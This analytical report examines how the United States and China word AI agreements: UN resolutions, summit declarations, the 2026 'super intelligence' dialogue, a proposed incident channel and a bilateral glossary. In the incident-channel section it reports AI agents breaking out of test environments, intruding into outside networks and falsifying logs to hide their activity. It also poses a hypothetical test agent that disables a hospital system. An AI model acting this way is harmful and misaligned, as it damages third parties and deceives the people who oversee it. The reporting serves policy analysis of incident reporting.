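- The Initiative supported discussions on a UN institution to govern AI. The resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, which Washington had long accepted.

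Each of these changes removed something American officials would probably have resisted. Chinese drafters may have made some of them without being asked. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, did commend the United States for taking part in the consultations, Global Times reported. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the American mission, said the text matched the vision Washington had set out in March, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*.

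The two governments still disagreed about a clause they had both accepted. China's July resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI in a separate paragraph addressed to the whole international community. Almost the same words had appeared in the earlier American resolution, but halfway through a long paragraph about the private sector.

On the day of adoption, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used the phrase to criticize Washington. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu said such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment and called for their removal, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. In the same remarks he thanked the United States for its positive role. American officials could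 accept the wording because it did not mention investment or export controls, but the omission also let Fu say it covered them.

### Limiting the scope and multiplying the adjectives

Both resolutions apply only to the "non-military domain". This allowed governments with large AI weapons programmes to support strong-sounding principles without asking their defence ministries to accept them. It also gave American officials an answer to Fu, since they could call the chip controls a military matter that the resolution does not cover. The limit works less well in practice, because the same model can find software flaws for a bank or for an army, and the principles would apply only to the bank's use.

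Both resolutions also tie safe AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger by 2030. Many developing countries had little reason to spend diplomatic effort on the dangers of models they could not build, but they had good reason to support a text that promised help with infrastructure and training. The March resolution also reassured them that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal note from the American Society of International Law, identifies the link to the development goals and the resolution's broad support as the main differences from earlier AI principles.

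The legal note traces the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The General Assembly explained the phrase only with more adjectives. In the March text, it means systems that are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and international law, "privacy preserving, sustainable development oriented, and responsible". The July text repeats the list without the last three items. Development appears throughout the July resolution, so its absence from the list probably means little. The omission of "privacy preserving" is more likely to be significant, but no delegate seems to have explained it publicly.

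The resolution sets no test for any of these adjectives. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss Taiwan's political status except in Beijing's terms. A Chinese regulator could call it reliable and ethical because it passed the national standard, while an American official could say it fails on human rights. Neither could use the resolution to prove the other wrong. To define the adjectives properly, the two governments would have had to agree on a test and on who would run it, which they almost certainly could not have done in three months.

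Translation made the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" easier for Beijing to accept. Because *anquan* covers both "safe" and "secure", the UN's Chinese title uses it once and then adds 可靠 (*kekao*), which means "reliable". The Chinese title reads "safe, reliable and trustworthy", so a Chinese reader may not notice that the English version mentions security.

### The summit declarations

A country can refuse an AI summit declaration more easily than a UN resolution. The host government drafts the declaration for one meeting, and a country that dislikes the text can decline to sign without voting against anything.

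All 28 countries attending the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the European Union, agreed to Britain's declaration. It called for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, which it called "frontier AI". The declaration was much more specific about the danger than about the response, and said that countries' approaches could differ according to national circumstances. It also mentioned development and the digital divide, which mattered to Beijing.

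The summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union, but not China, endorsed a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI that referred to protecting "democratic values". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed on a longer statement, in which they proposed to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign, and gave no public reason. It may have objected to the thresholds, or to joining a process that a small group of American allies had begun the day before. China endorsed a general text on military AI in The Hague but later declined a more detailed one on the same subject in Seoul, which is some evidence that the detail in the ministers' statement was the obstacle.

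At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet". The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States did not publicly say which clauses it rejected, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that American AI would stay free of ideological bias.

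Eleven months before the Paris summit, the United States had included the ideas behind "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its definition of trustworthy AI. But by the time of the summit, Trump had ordered federal agencies to end programmes on diversity, equity and inclusion, begun to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. His officials probably associated "inclusive" with the diversity programmes and "sustainable" with the climate agreement.

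American statements at the UN a few months later, in the summer of 2025, support this explanation. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments*, an American delegate announced that Washington would stop routinely endorsing the 2030 Agenda, which contains the development goals. At the same meeting, the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia. The delegate called the resolution's support for the 2030 Agenda incompatible with US sovereignty and formally dissociated the United States from the paragraph expressing it.

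China gave up almost nothing by signing the Paris statement. "Inclusive" fits its demand that developing countries share in AI, and Chinese diplomats often speak of sustainable development. The statement did not require China to change its rules on chatbots or publish tests of its models. Washington and Beijing would both have accepted the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in 2024, so China's approval does not explain why the United States rejected them in 2025.

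Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, including China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had not signed the Paris declaration a year earlier. The Indian drafters called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI, and gave much of the text to access, skills and economic growth. They presented the new initiatives as voluntary, referred to respect for national sovereignty, and treated AI's demand for energy as a matter of efficiency. An American official could read the text as support for innovation, while a Chinese official could read it as support for wider access. Because the declaration created no means of governing AI, Washington signed it even though its representative, Michael Kratsios, had rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

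### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly went further than the summits by creating two continuing bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. Its reports should be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but should not tell governments what to do about it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting, with no power to make rules, where governments and other groups discuss policy.

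The negotiators limited the resolution to non-military AI, as in 2024. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* found that the draft of 24 June 2025 added an explicit statement of this limit. That draft also allowed the panel to form working groups, consult outside experts, and report to the Assembly up to twice a year.

The General Assembly adopted the text by consensus, which means only that no country asked for a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records statements from the European Union and from the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, but none from the United States on the AI text. The American silence was probably deliberate, because at the same meeting the American delegate demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and a group of former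 Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still demanded capacity-building and a real part in decisions. China announced its support for both bodies in September, according to AI Safety in China, and suggested that its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization could complement them.

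Washington's acceptance ended in February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the experts and the United States asked for a vote. The United Nations recorded 117 countries in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been called. The American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia.

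The resolution's wording had not changed since August, so it cannot explain the American vote. A list of 40 people with three-year terms is harder to ignore than a commitment to create a panel some day, especially for an administration that had since told the Security Council that it rejected international control of AI.

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, universities and other groups had sent over 1,500 written contributions, according to Mediafax's *Semnal de alarmă la ONU*. Governments put capacity building first, while most other kinds of participant put safety first. This helps explain why UN texts on AI contain so much about development. Governments negotiate the texts, and the scientists and campaigners who care most about safety have no vote.

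UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that the choice was whether to govern AI together or let it "govern us". Thomas-Greenfield had used nearly the same words to argue for the American resolution when she introduced it in March 2024, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Two years later, Guterres was using the argument to support something the American government opposed.

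China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" and put capacity-building at the centre of its work. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. Washington also promises its partners sovereignty, so the word itself caused no disagreement, but Jia's definition made it a complaint about American pressure.

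| Text | Words that mattered | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, March 2024 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | Led the text | Co-sponsored |
| General Assembly, July 2024 | "Equal opportunities"; "non-discriminatory business environment" | Co-sponsored | Led the text, then cited it against US investment curbs |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Frontier AI"; "catastrophic" harm | Signed | Signed |
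| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Inclusive and sustainable" | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Secure and trustworthy AI; voluntary initiatives | Signed | Signed |
| General Assembly, August 2025 | "Governance"; "non-prescriptive" reports | Let it pass without a recorded statement | Supported |
| General Assembly, February 2026 | Names of the panel's members | Voted against | Voted in favour |

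### Does wording this broad commit anyone?

Critics say that a text everyone can sign does not bind anyone. BNN Bloomberg (2024) called the July resolution "largely symbolic", and some campaigners complained that the New Delhi declaration was too generic to protect the public.

Neither of the General Assembly's two 2024 resolutions on AI gives the United States or China a duty that an outsider could check. UN drafters use a rough scale of verbs, on which "resolves" is stronger than "calls upon", which is stronger than "encourages". In both texts the Assembly "resolves" to bridge digital divides, an aim with no deadline and no agreed measure. Most of the detailed safety advice in the March text comes under "encourages", and governments need follow it only "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. The July text contains a task with a date, but it falls to the UN Secretary-General,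 who had to report on the problems of developing countries by the Assembly's eightieth session.

China and the United States have also each acted in ways that the other considers contrary to what they signed. China finalised its political tests for chatbots after endorsing AI "in full respect" of human rights. The United States tightened its chip controls after endorsing a non-discriminatory business environment. Each could cite the wording in its defence, and neither appears to have faced any consequences at the UN.

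The refusals are harder to explain if the words commit no one. A government that thought "inclusive and sustainable" was empty could have signed in Paris and forgotten about it. Washington may have refused mainly to impress voters at home, since refusing did it little harm. But its delegates also dissociated themselves from a single paragraph about the 2030 Agenda in a resolution on Central Asia, which few American voters will have heard of. They seem to have believed that other governments can hold them to a phrase once it has been repeated often enough, and Fu's use of the business clause suggests they were at least partly right.

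Vague texts can also lead to more definite ones. The March resolution anticipated a Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted that September, and the compact led to the panel and the Dialogue. After the July resolution, China and Zambia set up a "Group of Friends" on capacity-building, and representatives of 35 developing countries attended a workshop in Beijing in May 2025, though AI Safety in China found few details of how the wider programme would work. These modest results mostly concern development and expertise, where the two governments' interests conflict least. Broad wording has so far produced nothing comparable on chip controls or the testing of advanced models.

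The panel's experts can issue warnings that the declarations could not, because the experts do not need Washington and Beijing to agree on each sentence. In their preliminary report, published a week before the Geneva meeting, they warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's growing abilities.

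## "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence": the 2026 dialogue with two names

Washington and Beijing needed two summits and several rounds of talks to reach their direct agreement on AI in 2026. The agreement is only a few sentences long, much shorter than any United Nations text, and its American and Chinese versions use different names for the technology.

### From Beijing to Washington

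American officials were exploring an emergency channel with China on AI before Trump flew to Beijing in May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. A senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication like those the two countries already had on other sensitive subjects, but that its form was "yet to be determined".

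Biden's officials had hoped for something similar. Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A channel for reporting accidents gives them less reason for suspicion, because it does not limit what either country may build.

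In May Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between governments. By July officials were planning talks for September, ahead of Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda, along with the risks of advanced models, so the dispute over distillation was likely to come up.

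The preparatory talks took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the trade official Jamieson Greer met a team led by China's vice premier, He Lifeng. LB.ua, citing the German broadcaster DW, reported that Bessent afterwards spoke of a "US-China dialogue on AI" and said Washington had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

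Two days later Trump announced that his administration would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The Chinese team had discussed an "AI dialogue" with Bessent before this change, which probably helps explain why the two published texts otherwise match so closely.

### The two texts

The White House published its fact sheet late in the evening of 25 September. The Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), appeared about ten hours later. The passages on AI, with the American wording as The Korea Times quoted it, compare as follows:

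| | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
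| Agreement on the new term | Claimed | Not mentioned |

Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the September talks as the first.

The last row matters most. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list of eight items has no item about the term, though it includes one about two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The two texts otherwise agree on AI almost clause by clause, so Chinese officials probably left out the agreement on the term on purpose.

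### How Beijing avoided answering

Trump's own account was weaker than his fact sheet. He wrote on social media that Xi, "like almost everyone else", had "seemed to like" the new name, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Xi could have liked the name, or been polite about it, without agreeing to use it.

The Chinese foreign ministry's reply that it "respects the US side's wording" differs slightly between English versions. China "respects their choice of the term" in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and "respects the phrase used by the US side" in Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. All three versions attribute the term to the US. The ministry's spokesperson did not adopt it for China or accuse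 Trump of misreporting what Xi had said.

In a part of the reply that has attracted less attention, the spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that the parties could hold further discussions to "seek consensus". This implied that the two presidents had not already agreed on the term, which was as close as the ministry came to contradicting the White House. It also left Beijing free to accept the new name later.

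A plain refusal would have embarrassed Trump at the end of a friendly state visit, over a word that did China no harm. Plain acceptance would have meant changing a term that appears in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, in Chinese regulations and in the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua posted its English report of the reply eleven minutes after its English list of outcomes, which suggests the ministry had prepared the answer in advance.

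Each government has since kept to its own term. The White House announced that Trump signed an executive order on 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". In Shenzhen in November, Xi spoke of AI, while Trump favoured cooperation on "super intelligence", according to the Chinese readout. In September Trump had said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 20 November he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

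The new name can also be an argument for caution. "Problem is, it may be too super," Trump told reporters on the day he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

### What the name does to the scope

Researchers had been using "superintelligence" for something much narrower than AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word widely known, defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field that matters. A spam filter, for example, is AI but falls far short of that definition.

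The American documents can therefore support at least three readings:

- SI means all AI. This fits the executive order, which replaces one term with the other.
- SI means systems far beyond human ability, as in technical writing. A channel for "SI incidents" would then have little or nothing to report today.
- SI means some newer systems. BelTA, the Belarusian state news agency, translated the White House sentence into Russian as an agreement on what to call "the relevant new technologies". If the translation is accurate, somebody still has to decide which technologies are relevant.

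The administration almost certainly intends the broadest reading, under which the American and Chinese texts cover the same things. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could still cite one of the two narrower readings. The loophole slightly favours Washington, since the Chinese text uses "AI" and leaves no room for that excuse.

The change also takes away a word that negotiators may need. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. In Washington's new vocabulary, that would sound like a ban on all AI. A diplomat who wanted to discuss only the most powerful systems would need another name for them. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, has already had to use "advanced super intelligence".

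The White House writes "super intelligence" as two words, while researchers usually write it as one. A translator has no simple way to show this difference in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Global Times used the one-word spelling in its English report of the ministry's reply.

### "Acknowledge" in 1979

The two governments have had a much more serious mismatch in wording since they established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. In the English text of their joint communiqué, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. To acknowledge a position is to note that somebody holds it. The Chinese text uses 承认 (*chengren*), which can mean "acknowledge" but can also mean "recognise" or "admit".

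The same Chinese verb appears earlier in the communiqué, where the English text says that the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China. A Chinese reader, who sees one verb where the English has two, may conclude that Washington recognised Beijing's claim to Taiwan as well as its government. The Chinese version of the 1972 communiqué had used a weaker verb, 认识到 (*renshi dao*), roughly "is aware". When American senators raised the change in 1979, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher answered that Washington regarded the English text as binding.

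This is constructive ambiguity at its most successful. President Jimmy Carter could tell Congress that he had not endorsed China's claim, and Deng Xiaoping could tell the Communist Party that the Americans had accepted it. Both governments gained embassies, trade and a partner against the Soviet Union, but they put off the dispute over Taiwan. It returned within months, when Congress passed a law providing for arms sales to the island. The governments needed another communiqué on those sales in 1982, and they still disagree about what it requires. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi again urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

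The ministry used "respects" in 2026 to take note of an American word, much as Washington used "acknowledges" in 1979 to take note of a Chinese position. The 2026 arrangement is looser because the governments published separate texts instead of one communiqué in two languages, and neither signed the other's term. Far less also depends on the wording, since a disagreement over whether to say SI or AI will not start a war.

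But the incident channel needs more precise wording than the communiqué did. The 1979 wording let both sides postpone a decision that neither intended to make soon. Officials using the channel may have only a few hours to decide whether an event falls under the agreement, and vague wording would not help them.

### An agent in a hospital

Both governments use the word "incident", but neither has publicly defined it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the American fact sheet does not define it, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what kind of notification each side would give. On 20 September Bessent spoke of incidents that threaten national security, but by 10 November he was speaking of "serious incidents", which could include much more.

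A hypothetical case shows what a definition would have to settle. An American company is testing an AI agent's ability to break into computers. The agent is supposed to attack only practice machines, but it finds a route to the open internet, enters a Chengdu hospital's network and disables the patient admissions system.

The company would call this an accident, because nobody told the agent to do it. The hospital would see an attack, because something broke in and stopped its work. The police might want to treat it as a crime, but hacking laws generally require intent, and no person intended this. A Chinese intelligence officer would have to consider whether the Americans had attacked deliberately and prepared the story about a test as an excuse.

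Computer logs would normally help to answer him. But when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. American engineers could therefore hand over, in good faith, records that the agent had altered. The case is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for health data.

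Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, interviewed by VOA, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The hospital case belongs in the first group if the company is telling the truth, but officials in Beijing would have to respond before they knew whether it was. This is a reason to notify early and describe only what has happened, leaving intent for later. It would also be a reason to let either side use the channel to ask a question without accusing the other.

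Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Otherwise Washington could learn about the hospital from the Chinese. A 2025 California law gives developers of the most advanced models up to 15 days to tell a state office that they have lost control of a model and someone has been hurt, or less if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators between one and four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. In this example, Chinese officials could know about the damage long before American officials knew its cause, so Beijing might ask Washington about it before Washington had sent a warning.

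Triolo also thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutions. The obvious American candidate is CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, which already deals with AI companies. China's institute is a network of universities and research bodies, so Beijing might prefer a regulator that can give orders to companies.

**How serious must it be?** The experts suggested different triggers. For Triolo, a likely one would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, and gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Applied to a mild and a severe version of the case, the possible thresholds give these results:

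| Threshold | Agent enters the network and leaves without damage | Agent stops admissions for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Notify | Notify |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No need | Notify |
| Threat to national security (Bessent, September) | Probably no need | Arguable |
| "SI" in the technical sense | No need | No need |

A low threshold would produce many messages, and each would reveal something about a company's systems or a country's weak points. LB.ua noted in September that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported cases of their agents breaking into other companies' systems during safety tests, so the American side alone could have sent frequent messages. A high threshold would protect secrets but miss harmless break-ins that give warning of worse ones. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability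 depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

A sensible compromise would be to send the other side a brief notice whenever an agent crosses the border without permission, and to give more detail only if there is damage. Sisson would quickly send both leaders the most serious cases, those that affect nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

Deliberate attacks are harder to include because a government that had ordered one would not report it, so the channel would mostly carry accusations from the victim. These might resemble Bessent's remarks on 20 November about "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report on the Singaporean news site AsiaOne. If Washington made such complaints through the channel, Chinese officials might stop answering it, as they have sometimes done with military hotlines.

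The armed forces are also working on their own line. Their new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites the South China Morning Post. If the hospital in Chengdu belonged to the Chinese army, it would be unclear which line to use.

### Whether the dialogue has met

On 10 November Bessent described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The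 Pentagon usually uses the word "judgment", while Xi says "control".

Bessent spoke of the channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) could suggest that it was already running, but the speech it reports announced no completed round of talks. VOA had expected the next round during or around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

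The accounts from Shenzhen do not confirm that the November round took place. Xinhua reported Xi's call for more communication on AI risks but did not mention a dialogue meeting or the channel. Bessent's television interview the next day was about humans in military decisions. Trump announced his guardrails without details or a date, although in September he had been reluctant to add any for fear of losing the American lead. As of 21 November, neither the November round nor a working channel had been publicly confirmed. Officials may have met quietly or could still meet before the month ended, but the Pentagon had announced the military group's meeting openly.

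Both governments could still claim to have kept their promise, because they promised an "exchange" without saying who would take part. The Korea Times wrote in September that the phrase appeared to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, a conversation between Trump and Xi would count, even if no specialists from either side had discussed any incidents.

Observers disagree about how much to expect. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but that talks could still build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied with a first conversation about how each side sees the risks. Kuo Yu-jen, a professor in Taiwan, said in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's goal in the year's three summits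 had been "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

Kuo was speaking about trade and Taiwan as well as AI. Delay is a less convincing motive for an accident channel, because the channel would protect China too. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan told Global Times that the Americans seemed to want both countries to manage the risks jointly while the United States kept its technological advantage. Bessent has said much the same, so the two sides understand each other on this point.

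Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Before then, each government could name the office that will answer calls on the channel and agree to a test call, without first settling what to call the technology.

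## Glossaries and unofficial talks as a way to fix meanings

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents without publicly defining "incident." By then, experts from both countries had spent about three years comparing definitions of other AI terms through the Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

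### How the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary came about

The dialogue began in October 2019, and participants published nothing about it for the first few years. Several of them later described the work in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?* (2025). Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos. Chris Meserole, one of the founders, thought the most valuable ones explained how AI systems can fail, because a government that believes its rival ignores the dangers has a reason to neglect safety too. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote accident scenarios that did not reveal whose system had failed. Americans and Chinese later played war games on mixed teams.

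Dong Ting of CISS recalled that everyone agreed AI risks needed to be managed but kept asking what the risks were. The teams therefore set up a working group on terminology. They discussed the first six terms in Munich on 18 February 2024. According to Brookings, the terms were lethality, weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, unmanned systems, human-machine interaction, and the pair "autonomy and automation". The teams compared definitions that their governments' agencies had already published.

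Each team published its own half of the glossary in August 2024. The American half, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), relies heavily on Pentagon documents. The Chinese half, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), relies on military reference works, national standards and China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons. Four of the 14 members of the Chinese working group worked at or had retired from military universities.

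The teams wrote parallel definitions because each wanted to know exactly what the other meant. A compromise definition could have hidden the differences they were looking for. But Xiao Qian of CISS seems to have hoped for more than parallel definitions, since she said an earlier joint glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged the teams to seek consensus on an AI glossary.

The China Daily article *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) describes a "shared glossary" that gave experts a common framework. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the dialogue, called it a "common glossary". Either description could lead readers to think the two sides had agreed on what the words mean.

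The teams then turned to terms about AI risk. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they proposed 20 in Munich in February 2025, and each side defined nine of them. They added "loss of control" in January 2026.

### Four entries side by side

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to ensure that an attack is lawful, and have the training to control a tested weapon | People confirm critical steps, including the target and the strike; "not an official military term" |
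| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | A system does not work towards the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and step in |
| Transparency | How much information people can get about a system | People can understand how a system works, provided that this does not harm national interests |
| Decision point | A time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision | No exact equivalent; the nearest term covers how a commander interprets orders from above and decides what his troops will do |

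The Chinese entry on human control is stricter than the American one in one respect, because it requires a person to confirm each target before the strike. A drone that picks out a radar and dives into it without anyone's approval would not meet the Chinese definition, but could meet the American one if its operator was well informed. This might surprise an American negotiator who knew only that China wants to ban very few autonomous weapons. The negotiator could not hold the Chinese armed forces to the entry, though, because the phrase has no official standing with them.

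The Chinese experts also treat "controllability" as another name for human control, and explain it as bringing human judgment into the development and use of AI. The Pentagon's "judgment" and Xi's "control" may therefore be closer in meaning than they appear.

Different understandings of "loss of control" could cause confusion during an emergency call. CISS counts it as loss of control when extremists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. If the governments had promised to report every loss of control, a Chinese official might call about a terrorist group that got a nerve agent recipe from a chatbot. The American taking the call would probably class this as misuse and might waste time asking which system had escaped.

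The same Chinese entry borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to support the group and help organise or plan its operations, while "effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act. If an American company's test agent broke into a hospital's network in Chengdu without orders to do so, the company would probably have had overall control of the agent but not effective control of the break-in. The entry does not choose between the tests, so lawyers for the company and the hospital could both cite it.

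An American who secured a promise of "transparent" model testing might see a withheld result as a breach, although the Chinese definition of transparency allows results to be withheld. American agencies keep test results secret too, but the American definition does not mention this exception. American planners could also turn a rule requiring human control "at every decision point" into a list of moments when a person must act, whereas Chinese officers might take it to mean that commanders should carry out their superiors' intentions.

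### What the glossary left open

The American half has no entry for "incident". Its closest entry, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", covers only military systems, so it would exclude the hospital case. Neither half defines "safety" or "security", both of which *anquan* can mean.

In *此安全非彼安全* (2026), Zhao Xingyu of Wuhan University proposes that Chinese computer scientists and engineers keep *anquan* for "safety" and translate "security" as *anbao* (安保). This would make technical papers clearer, but he would leave existing legal terms and the names of standards unchanged, so diplomats would still encounter *anquan* in both senses.

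Some of the exact definitions give odd results. The American experts define a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's people or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or habitable land unusable. The first threshold is roughly 70 million people in the United States and 280 million in China, so a pathogen that permanently harmed 60 million Americans would not meet it.

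The June 2026 report by Tsinghua CISS is more useful for the incident channel because one of its authors, Qi Haotian of Peking University, proposes what a first message should contain:

- when the incident happened;
- which sector it affects;
- how confident the sender is about who or what caused it;
- any signs that someone has faked the evidence;
- what the sender has done to stop it spreading.

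Qi wants officials to use the channel to establish whether a dangerous malfunction is real and whether it is spreading, and to discuss blame later. In the hospital case, officials could fill in his form before agreeing on whether to call the event an accident or an attack.

In the same report, Sun Chenghao suggests extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and using unofficial talks to work out which ones. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and would instead have experts examine each step of deployment and decision-making for risks. Lu Chuanying observes that Chinese strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields. A US draft built around AGI would therefore rely on a term missing from those documents.

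### Whether negotiators have used glossaries

There is little evidence for Forrest's claim that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The experts had agreed on the principle before they published any definitions, and neither half of the 2024 glossary has an entry on the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China instead traces the statement to the official talks in Geneva.

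Earlier glossaries have a similar record. In 2008, the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published an English-Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. Matching terms across the two languages helps interpreters, but it does not show whether officials on each side mean the same thing by them. Negotiators are not known to have used the glossary in any official talks.

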